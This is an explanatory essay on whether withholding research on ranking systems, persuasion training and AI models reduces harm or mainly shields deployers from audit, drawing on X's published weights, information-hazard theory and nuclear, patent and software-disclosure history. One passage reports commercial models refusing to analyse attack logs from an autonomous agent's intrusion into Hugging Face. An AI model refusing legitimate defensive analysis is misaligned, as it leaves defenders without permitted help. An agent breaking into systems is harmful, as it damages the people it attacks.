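# Does Withholding Research on Optimization Methods Reduce Harm or Only Reduce Scrutiny?

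## What is being withheld, and from whom?

An optimization method adjusts a system so that it scores higher on a chosen measure, called the objective. The objective can be almost anything a computer can count, such as clicks, changed opinions or correct answers. Social media companies use optimization methods in their ranking systems, the software that selects and orders the posts, videos or search results a person sees. AI companies use them to train language models.

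Companies withhold much of their research on optimization methods, and researchers and governments sometimes do the same. Defenders say that publication would give the methods to people who want to manipulate or defraud others. Critics reply that the organisations able to do the most harm already have the methods, so secrecy mainly blocks auditors. An auditor is anyone who examines what a system does and is independent of the organisation running it, such as an academic, journalist, campaign group, hired evaluator or regulator. "The algorithm" has several parts, though both camps tend to speak of it as one thing that a company either reveals or hides. A small feed is enough to show the parts separately.

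### A feed with three posts

Ana opens a social media app, and the ranking system has three posts to put in order for her. A model trained on users' past behaviour predicts the probability that she will like each post, reply to it or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that somebody at the company chose, and adds up the results:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (report weight × chance of a report)

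The post with the highest score goes on top. The probabilities in the table are made up, but the starting weights are ones X (formerly Twitter) published in August 2026. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 5, according to Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, which cites Business Insider. A report counted minus 234, according to JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the same code.

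| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Local news story | 10% | 3% | 0.02% | 0.153 | 0.033 |
| Political taunt | 5% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.191 | −0.129 |

The sum for the taunt is 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.08 − 234 × 0.001, or 0.191. Ana sees the taunt first, then the news, then her friend's photo. If the company cuts the reply weight from 5 to 1 and changes nothing else, the order reverses. With these probabilities, the taunt ranks first when the reply weight is above about 4.24 and last when it is below about 4.08. Someone who knew the formula and every probability, but not the reply weight, could not tell which post Ana sees first.

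JOPR explains that the weights for reports and likes multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past reports and likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the score at all. Many users of X divided the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

Real feeds use the same sum with more terms. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, cite leaked TikTok documents in which the score is a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time. Staff usually choose the weights by hand, using user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users. Facebook once weighted every emoji reaction, including anger, five times as heavily as an ordinary like, and internal evidence linked the weight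 on anger to more misinformation and toxic content.

### Five things a company can keep back

The general method behind Ana's feed is to predict, multiply, add, and sort. A rival needs this method, but any serious rival in ranking already has it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the code that Twitter released in March 2023. He found a standard system like those most large platforms run, built on "a well-known template". An auditor needs the method too, but mostly to know what else to ask for.

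Weights and settings are the numbers that the recipe leaves open and the switches that turn parts of the system on and off. The auditor needs these badly because they determine which behaviour the system rewards, but a rival can manage without them because it has to tune its own weights to its own users anyway. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) illustrates the limits of a release without them. It traces the finished timeline back to the components that produce it, using the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X published in September 2025. At 13 points, code on the live path depended on something that X had left out. The omissions included the values that X actually used for its 30 ranking weights. The public code set them all to 0.0, which would make all three posts in Ana's feed tie.

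X has alternated between publishing and withholding its ranking weights. It published them in 2023, when a reply that drew an answer from the post's author counted 75 times as much as a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A rewritten release in January 2026 left the weights out, and X restored them in August 2026. The values have since changed. According to one user's reading of the code, which he follows closely, a like counted 0.708 by December, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 to 55.72 (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). Published weights therefore go out of date within months, so an auditor needs dated versions.

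A platform can also withhold the trained model, which turns a user and a post into probabilities. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social platforms, explained that he could not reproduce X's feed from the January 2026 release because it included the code but not the model. With the August release, outsiders could run the ranker themselves, according to X's vice president of product in a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

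Withholding a model can hide a decision that was once visible in the code. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found no such multipliers still in use in the 2025 code. Subscriber status is now one of many inputs to the ranking model, and nobody outside X can tell from the code whether it raises or lowers a post's score. An auditor could settle the question by testing the model, without having a copy of it. Bekavac and Mayer suggest comparing scores for matched posts with the subscriber flag switched on and off. A rival would want a copy to save the cost of training, though a model fitted to one platform's users would probably predict less well on another's.

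The fourth item is data on what people saw and did, which a rival would probably pay the most for. The reason, according to Narayanan, is that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms behave much more alike than two models trained with the same algorithm on different data. An auditor would instead use the data to check whether taunts reach more people than news stories, and a sample of users' feeds may be enough for that.

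The last category is findings about effects, the results of a company's own experiments and studies. Even complete code does not reveal these. Narayanan pointed out that a doubled score does not mean doubled reach, because users react to what they see and the system reacts to them in turn. The gain for subscribers could have been smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, and only Twitter could have known, provided it had run the test. Such a finding gives a rival a hint about what to try, but it may fully answer an auditor's question.

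The needs of rivals and auditors overlap most on the model and the data. Auditors gain far more than rivals from disclosure of the weights and findings, but disclosing the weights also helps people who post on the platform and want to game it. A spammer has no use for the general method and can do little with old data, but would benefit from knowing that replies count ten times as much as likes, which is the same information the auditor wants.

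### Persuasion and reinforcement learning

The other work in dispute applies the same idea to different objectives. In persuasion training, the objective is to change people's opinions. People state their views before and after reading messages written by a language model, and the model is trained to write more messages like the ones that changed their views.

AI companies use reinforcement learning (RL) in post-training, the stage after a language model has learned from large amounts of text. In RL, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score can come from a simple check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how well an output will score.

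All five items have counterparts here. A laboratory can withhold the training procedure, the reward settings, the finished model, the training examples, or its measurements of the model's effects on users. Unlike with feeds, the general method itself may be secret.

### How organisations withhold, and why

The simplest form of withholding is not to publish. An embargo delays publication for a fixed time, as some AI laboratories do with their papers. In a staged release, the developer first releases a weaker version or gives access to a small group, then widens the release if nothing goes wrong. A platform can also close its API, the interface through which outside software requests data, or charge more than researchers can afford, as X did in 2023. Contracts can give researchers access on conditions, such as letting the company read the paper before publication. Lawyers can also threaten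 researchers who collected data without permission.

Partial release is harder to classify. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that X's January 2026 code was a "redacted" version that gave "a pretense that they're being transparent for releasing code". A release can also mislead by including too much. Bekavac and Mayer found that X had left disconnected code from 2023 in its 2025 repository, with 36 references to parameters that no longer existed there. An auditor who did not check which code still ran could easily have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

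Organisations usually give one of four reasons. One is misuse, the fear that somebody will use the method against other people, which is strongest for persuasion and powerful AI models. Privacy applies to data and to models trained on it, and Narayanan accepted it as a sound reason for Twitter to withhold both. It doesn't justify withholding weights, because a number such as 5 contains no personal information. Trade secrecy can apply to all five items, though it is a weak reason to withhold a recipe that every competitor already follows.

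Platforms say they hide safety rules in particular to prevent gaming. Twitter's 2023 release omitted even the training code for most of the models that detect rule-breaking posts, out of concern that people would use it to evade them. It is less clear how much harm gaming does. Milli and colleagues modelled two producers who compete for one user's attention and can each spend effort on baiting clicks or likes. Both end up spending the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the better item is as likely to rank first as if neither had tried. The producers waste effort, but the user loses nothing. That result assumes that gaming is equally hard for both producers, and it may well be easier for a spam operation than for a newsroom.

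A fifth reason, which companies seldom state, is to protect their reputation. Leaked Facebook documents recorded that European political parties felt a change to the ranking had pushed them towards negative messages and more extreme positions. A company has an obvious motive to withhold a finding like that, and concerns about privacy or gaming would not explain withholding it.

Outsiders can rarely check which reason is the real one. Bekavac and Mayer point out that no one can judge from X's release whether trade secrecy or security justifies a given gap. X withheld its weights in January 2026 "for security reasons" and published them seven months later. Either the risk had always been modest or X had decided it was worth taking.

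### Two predictions

If withholding research on optimization methods reduces harm, misuse should come later or be rarer where organisations withheld the work than where they published it. If misuse comes just as soon and as often in both cases, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

If withholding only reduces scrutiny, we would expect deployers (the organisations and people who use the method on real people) to carry on as before while outside studies stop or come out late. Burnat and Davidson (2025) defend a version of this view in *The Accountability Paradox*, arguing that platforms have restricted independent oversight even as they rely more on AI. Evidence that auditors kept working at the same pace would count against the view that withholding only reduces scrutiny, as would evidence that secrecy had kept would-be deployers from using the method.

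Withholding research can reduce both harm and scrutiny, so the disagreement is over whether it reduces only scrutiny. Suppose the company behind Ana's feed keeps its reply weight secret. Someone who runs a hundred taunting accounts cannot be sure that baiting people into replies works, and may do less of it. But a researcher who suspects that the feed promotes taunts cannot confirm it, and the company goes on using the weight. The secrecy may then prevent some abuse by outsiders, but it also protects the company's own conduct from examination. Judging which effect is larger requires evidence about both.

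## Under what conditions would withholding reduce harm?

Publishing a method can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to guard against misuse. In 2019, AI researchers disagreed about which group gains more. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, but withheld the larger trained versions because it feared mass-produced fake reviews and fake news. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their copy to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover and released it so that others could develop defences.

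*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. It also notes that both sides of the debate over publication were borrowing their arguments from computer security.

### What attackers would gain

Publication matters less if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. An attacker may work out the method alone (independent rediscovery) or get it from another attacker, so one capable group can supply many weak ones. A state running a disinformation campaign may well employ people who could do the research. But most wrongdoers have less talent and computing power than a state, and Shevlane and Dafoe warned against reasoning only from the most capable. They also noted that many groups could rebuild a model from a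 research paper, but far fewer could have had the original idea.

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to disregard the possibility that someone else is about to publish the same thing, and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice suits a journal or professional body, which can set a rule for many people at once. But it overstates what a single laboratory achieves by withholding a method, because withholding delays nobody if three competitors publish the same method.

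Attackers must also be able to use the research. They have to find and understand it, and a paper may leave out so much that applying it takes money and skills they lack. Work meant for defence can help them too, because a forger can learn what to avoid from the design of a detector.

Publication therefore does most for people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what is released. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one, and a new scientific insight helps experts who had come close to finding it. A rival platform is well above the zone for the general method behind Ana's feed. Someone running a hundred taunting accounts is inside it for the reply weight, because estimating that number by experiment would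 take a great many trial posts, but anyone can use it once the company publishes it.

### What defenders would gain

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. Publishing cannot alert them to a threat they know about, and large technology companies may well have made the discovery first. Shevlane and Dafoe gave Facebook as an example of a defender with plenty of AI researchers. The benefit of publishing also depends on how many more people would start work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads.

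People who find software flaws often publish them after giving the maker time to prepare, because a patch may take only weeks, tends to remove the flaw completely and often installs itself over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had adopted the case for publishing without checking that the same conditions held for AI. Much AI misuse exploits people's habits. In a fraud reported in 2019, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. It worked because people trust a voice they know, which no software update can change. Telling the public to be more suspicious can do harm, since people may stop believing true things as well.

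Detection software could help, but it may help less than Grover's makers expected. Forgers can train against a detector. When the Grover team filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to spot, at least until the detector had trained on many of them. A detector that works in a laboratory may also be impractical outside it. For example, catching faked voices might mean monitoring everyone's calls and wrongly flagging many genuine ones.

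Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They argued from mechanisms, without measurements. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the wider benefits of openness, though they noted that it lets people see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. These are large omissions for ranking systems, because the organisation that holds the method is already using it on millions of people and may itself be the main source of harm. They came closest to addressing this in an appendix on unintended harm, where they mentioned the common claim that YouTube's recommendations favour radical content although nobody designed them to.

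### The case for caution

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be a detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or just an idea, because knowing that something works saves a competent person much of the search. Bostrom also described attention hazards. Someone looking for a way to do harm faces countless possibilities, and a warning that singles out the best ones shortens the search even if every fact in it was already public. Clumsy suppression can have the same effect, because secrecy signals that the information is valuable. A laboratory that announces a highly persuasive model but withholds the method for making it has therefore already disclosed that such a method exists.

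Whether withholding reduces harm also depends on the kind of information withheld. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) judged openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good. He worried more about openness about source code and science, because it could make competition so close that no developer could use a safety method that slowed it down and still win.

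Withheld research can be published later, but published research cannot be recalled. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that if AI systems that do research generate dangerous knowledge quickly, its spread may be irreversible, and that for some risks, such as biological ones, openness may no longer help defenders more than attackers. But a system that quickly discovers new methods can also quickly rediscover withheld ones, so secrecy would delay their spread for less time than it used to.

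Another argument for caution is that one person can make the decision for a whole group. Suppose several scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. All of them want what is best for the world, and all but one think publication is too risky. That scientist mentions the virus at a conference, and soon everyone knows about it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Everyone's estimate of the value of publishing contains some error, and whether the group's work becomes public depends on the most optimistic estimate.

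In their model, N people each estimate the true value V with a random error, and each publishes if their estimate is positive. If V is negative, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone publishes by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

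Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by holding a vote or imagining one. If they cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad ideas are equally common, each of four people should act only if they estimate the value to be greater than 1.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes create the same problem in reverse. Suppose any one of five reviewers at a company can block a paper, and the true value of publishing it is +1. With errors of the same size, at least one reviewer will mistakenly block it 58% of the time. A researcher at a platform who needs separate approval from managers, lawyers and press officers is in much the same situation.

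Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but thought that institutions often manage the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong thought the curse matters most where society has no such check, as with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and put future AI in all three groups.

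Bostrom and colleagues conceded that some historical cases count against the principle of deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among people with his security clearance. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold most people back, so anyone who favours silence should point to a specific harm. One commenter added that the curse assumes everybody is acting for the common good.

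For companies, the commenter's objection is the important one. The curse does not justify a platform in hiding an embarrassing finding, because the platform has a stake in the answer and its errors are unlikely to be random. Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and observed that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He cited an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz on military secrecy, which argued that insiders get their power from secrets and so naturally come to see publication as a threat. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a commentary on that essay, concludes that people can keep supporting secrecy well after it has become a hindrance, and that it is best reserved for short emergencies.

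The two sides disagree less about extreme cases. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) argues that AI safety researchers overuse secrecy, but accepts that someone who finds a way to train models 100 times faster should generally not share it.

### A model with four numbers

Some arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. The model here is this reference's own illustration, and its inputs are invented. Let H be the monthly harm if everyone who wants a method has it. Four more numbers describe the effect of withholding:

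- s is the share of that harm caused by those who already hold the method.
- L is the number of months by which withholding delays everyone else.
- D is the number of extra months before outsiders detect the harm the holders do.
- c is the fraction of the holders' harm that detection removes.

Withholding keeps newcomers from using the method for L months, which prevents (1 − s) × H × L of harm. It also puts off detection by D months, during which the holders go on doing harm that detection would have stopped. That costs c × s × H × D. H appears in both amounts and cancels, so withholding reduces harm on balance when

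(1 − s) × L > c × s × D

In one hypothetical case, a platform already uses a harmful ranking method on its users and accounts for 90% of the damage the method could do. A few smaller companies would copy the method within six months whether or not the platform published. In another, a laboratory has found a way to train very persuasive models. The few groups that have the method cause 10% of the potential harm, and the scammers who would cause the rest need two years to work it out.

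| | Platform | Persuasion recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Holders' share of the harm (s) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Months of delay for newcomers (L) | 6 | 24 |
| Extra months to detection (D) | 12 | 12 |
| Fraction of holders' harm that detection removes (c) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm prevented, (1 − s) × L | 0.6 | 21.6 |
| Harm prolonged, c × s × D | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are in months' worth of total harm. Secrecy about the platform's method prolongs nine times as much harm as it prevents. It would have to delay newcomers by 54 months, instead of 6, to break even. Secrecy about the persuasion recipe prevents 36 times as much harm as it prolongs, and would be worthwhile even if it delayed scammers by only three weeks.

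The result for the platform can reverse depending on c, the share of the platform's harm that detection removes. If the company ignores every critic and no regulator or advertiser forces it to change, c is zero and losing scrutiny does no harm. Withholding then reduces harm overall, however short the delay. But c needs to exceed only about 6% for secrecy to do more damage than good. Critics of secrecy therefore need to show both that secrecy obstructs scrutiny and that scrutiny changes what deployers do.

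### Where the model is too simple

Publication also helps third parties build defences, an effect missing from the inequality. If publishing would let them block a fraction b of all the harm during the L months, the left-hand side shrinks to (1 − s − b) × L, provided that defences and audits do not remove the same harm. Withholding the persuasion recipe would still be right unless defences could stop more than 87.5% of the harm. A software patch might stop that much, but a public warning about persuasive messages almost certainly would not. On the platform, defences that blocked a tenth of the harm would eliminate the benefit of delay.

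L also varies from person to person. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) modeled this in more detail for AI models that a developer could either control or release for anyone to download. Well-funded attackers can steal a model, use a foreign equivalent or train their own on its outputs (distillation), but small defenders often cannot. In Commey's baseline, attackers need 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute and defenders need 1.43. After a year of restriction, an attacker has a 61% chance of having one and a defender only 50%, so restriction has held back the defenders more. It does stop amateur attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model.

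Those rates are assumptions, so Commey tested how much they mattered by comparing four release policies across 2,048 combinations of values. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 18% of them. That share was 2.5% among the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% among those with the most. Narrowing the ranges for all the inputs cut the overall share to 8% and widening them raised it to 32%, so the totals mostly reflect the ranges Commey chose. The more useful finding is that restriction tends to be worthwhile when many people would misuse a capability and attackers are slow to find a substitute.

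Comparisons of downloadable and closed models give some evidence of how long such delays last. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, on cybersecurity tests, the leading downloadable models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. Commey, who relays these figures, cautions that a gap between release dates does not measure how long any particular attacker needs.

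Restrictions can hinder defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to Commey, commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because they contained real attack commands, and the company finished the work on GLM 5.2, a model it could run itself. One incident doesn't show how often restrictions have this effect.

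Insiders may reveal a problem, which would shorten D. Ellsberg didn't need permission to leak, and neither did whoever leaked Facebook's findings about political parties. If leaks cut D to one month in the platform example, the prolonged harm would fall from 5.4 to 0.45, and withholding would slightly reduce harm overall. The unilateralist's curse helps the public here, because the more employees know about a problem, the more likely one of them is to disclose it. A company can respond by telling fewer people. The law may also discourage disclosure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants wanted liability protections for organisations that disclose risks, because organisations without them may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

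Publishing research does not guarantee that anyone will check it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems behave acceptably. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and one person did all the coding, but much published work probably gets no independent scrutiny, and withholding such work would therefore lose little scrutiny.

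Secrecy can also hide the data needed to judge whether it reduces harm. Testing whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons may break security laws or treaties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, so researchers often measure help with harmless tasks such as making pharmaceuticals. Governments also classify much of the data on what states do with AI. The size of the risk is therefore very uncertain, and any estimate of H or s for these dangers is largely a guess.

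Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a neutral party does the calculation. The holder chooses what to withhold, while the public bears the loss c × s × D. A holder that would rather not be caught benefits from the same delay. Commey similarly argues that a developer earns revenue from restricted access whether or not the restriction protects anyone. Financial incentives can also favor open release, when a company gains users from it and strangers bear the harm from misuse.

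The holder can also decide item by item what to withhold. A company that cared only about misuse would hide its spam detection code but publish its finding that Ana's feed spreads taunts more widely than news.

Participants in the risk-modelling workshop favoured sharing general insights widely and sharing detailed parameters only with trusted technical bodies. Navaie worries that an exception for information hazards can become a cover for selective secrecy. He proposes that a review committee and a named external reviewer rule on each case and record it in a public log, so that the public would at least know that a developer had withheld something.

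## What did withholding achieve in nuclear physics, patents, cryptography and software?

Scientists, governments and companies have withheld dangerous knowledge many times, and most of these cases are now old enough for their outcomes to be judged. It is usually harder to tell whether secrecy caused those outcomes. If nobody misused the knowledge, secrecy may have worked, or the knowledge may have been less useful than its holders feared.

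### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 chemists in Germany found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus in two. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power electricity plants or bombs. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a reaction since 1933. Early in 1939 he began asking colleagues outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it.

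In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructed Szilard's campaign to withhold fission results from letters and interviews. By late March 1939, groups in Paris and at Columbia University in New York had each found that fission releases neutrons. The Paris group, led by Frédéric Joliot, had published this finding, but nobody had yet published how many neutrons were released. The Columbia group asked its journal to hold its papers. A laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate, and two prominent British physicists promised support. Under Szilard's plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, and would share copies privately among laboratories in four countries.

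Joliot refused to join the pact because he believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to it, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. His group also expected copies to reach Germany anyway and believed, because of a mistaken news release, that the important facts were already leaking out in America. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and a physicist in Britain decided to warn his government. Weart credits the French paper with setting off official nuclear research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is fairly direct evidence that publication can start a weapons programme, even when only one group refuses to withhold its results.

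A second attempt in 1940 worked. The war had already stopped British, French and German laboratories from publishing, so Szilard needed only Americans to agree. He held back his own paper on reactor design. Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist at Columbia, thought it absurd to suppress his measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, but he withheld it when a senior colleague asked. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Two Berkeley physicists reported the first step of that process in June, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

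Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists. The committee withheld sensitive papers and expected to publish them later under their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order. A Berkeley team discovered plutonium that December, but the details were not published until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

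Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement is the usual evidence that this silence held Germany back. A natural-uranium reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Graphite, a form of carbon, is far easier to get than heavy water, the main alternative. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured too much absorption in graphite, and the German programme chose heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

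Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated both sides' measurements with modern data and got an absorption of 7.7 millibarns for Bothe's sample, against 4.1 for the best American graphite of 1942 and 3.2 for pure carbon. The German graphite was unsuitable because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons. Bothe blamed the carbon itself, but another German physicist found the boron three months later. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

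Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940, and its steelworks were short of coke of any kind. The Americans found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and used the highest wartime priority to have a whole company make graphite from it.

Fermi's withheld figure was also right mostly by luck. He got 3.0 millibarns from commercial graphite that must have contained impurities, and when the measurement was repeated in 1942 the result was 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German programme, had already predicted 3.0. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have suspected his sample a few months sooner, but he would still have had no clean coke. Secrecy about graphite probably mattered much less than Weart supposed, though nobody knows what the German army would have attempted if it had known in 1940 that a graphite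 reactor could work.

The silence about plutonium did not keep the idea out of Germany. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a member of the German programme, proposed a similar way to produce material for a bomb. The silence was also informative to outsiders. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and inferred that the Americans were building a bomb.

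### Wartime patents

The US Patent Office withheld inventions on a much larger scale. From 1940 to 1945 it issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order halted examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad (Gross 2019, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*). The office lifted nearly all the orders together at the end of the war.

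Because the secrecy periods had a common end date, an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for about five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), using Gross's data, reports that secret applications filed in 1945 were cited 15% more often by later patents than those filed in 1940. Citations roughly measure how many later inventions build on an earlier one. The gap shows how much the extra secrecy reduced later invention only if the inventions of 1940 and 1945 were otherwise equally worth citing, which is uncertain for fields that changed as fast as radar.

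In the published version of the study, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Gross also found that companies that received the orders moved their patenting away from the affected classes of technology. The shift lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after most of the orders had ended. The orders also restricted commercial use and held back follow-on invention.

However, Gross concluded that the secrecy orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. This suggests that secrecy can work even when it involves thousands of inventors, although these inventors faced legal penalties and the war made the reason for secrecy plain. But the orders only hindered Germany or Japan if those countries would otherwise have used the inventions, which the study cannot show, and both had radar programmes of their own. The losses to the inventors' companies, and to anyone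 who would have built on their work, were easier to see.

### Software flaws

Software provides far more cases, and researchers can count attacks. A flaw in a program may let an intruder take over a computer until the maker issues a patch and users install it. Anyone who finds a flaw can tell the maker privately, tell everyone, or tell the maker first and everyone later.

Publishing software flaws does seem to make companies fix them sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from a public flaw database and from CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to the companies responsible. Disclosure made a company 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies patched severe flaws faster. They were slower when CERT/CC had not handled the report, which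 suggests that a trusted intermediary also speeds up patching.

The evidence on attacks is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic to them is suspicious. The study recorded attacks in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and compared them with 328 randomly chosen flaws. The recorded attacks used only 44 of these flaws.

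The study's simplest comparison takes the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next and subtracts the change for flaws that were still secret. On average, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a known flaw removed 0.48. But the table behind these averages seems to contain a sign error. Attacks on published, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, and the table records this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimated effect of publication to about 0.25, less than the study's standard error of 0.33, and eliminates the estimated benefit of patching.

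The study's other methods disagree. A regression that compared each flaw with itself over time estimated that publication added 0.11 attacks a day, and that attacks rose by another 0.17 a day once a patch was available. A model designed for data with many zeros estimated that patching removed about 31 attacks a day, which is hard to believe because the honeypots recorded fewer than one a day for the average flaw. A more useful descriptive finding is that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if there was one. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker fixed, so a patch discloses the flaw.

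A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that their finders had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of their potential targets. According to a summary on a Temple University course site, the total number of attacks did not change, but they came earlier and the flaw was useful to attackers for less time. Limited disclosure therefore gave defenders more time, which helps only if they use it.

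Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published working attack code before a patch existed, attackers gained an average head start of 47 days. Early release of the code also did not make companies fix the flaws faster, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This doesn't contradict the 29-day gain, because the earlier study timed the software makers who write patches, while Kenna looked at the security teams who install them. Since Kenna's sample contained only flaws that attackers had chosen to exploit, the head start for an ordinary flaw may be smaller.

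Together, these results favour telling the maker first and everyone else after a deadline. The threat of publication pushes the maker to write the patch, and the wait keeps attackers from getting a month to exploit the flaw before it is fixed. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical model that reached the same conclusion, finding that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy.

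That compromise assumes that attackers do not already know about the flaw, an assumption that has become much less safe. Google's threat analysts found that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative figures mean that the average attack began before the patch came out. The average covers only exploited flaws, so it does not show that attackers find most flaws first. But they often are the first to find the flaws that do damage, and keeping those flaws secret then protects only the maker.

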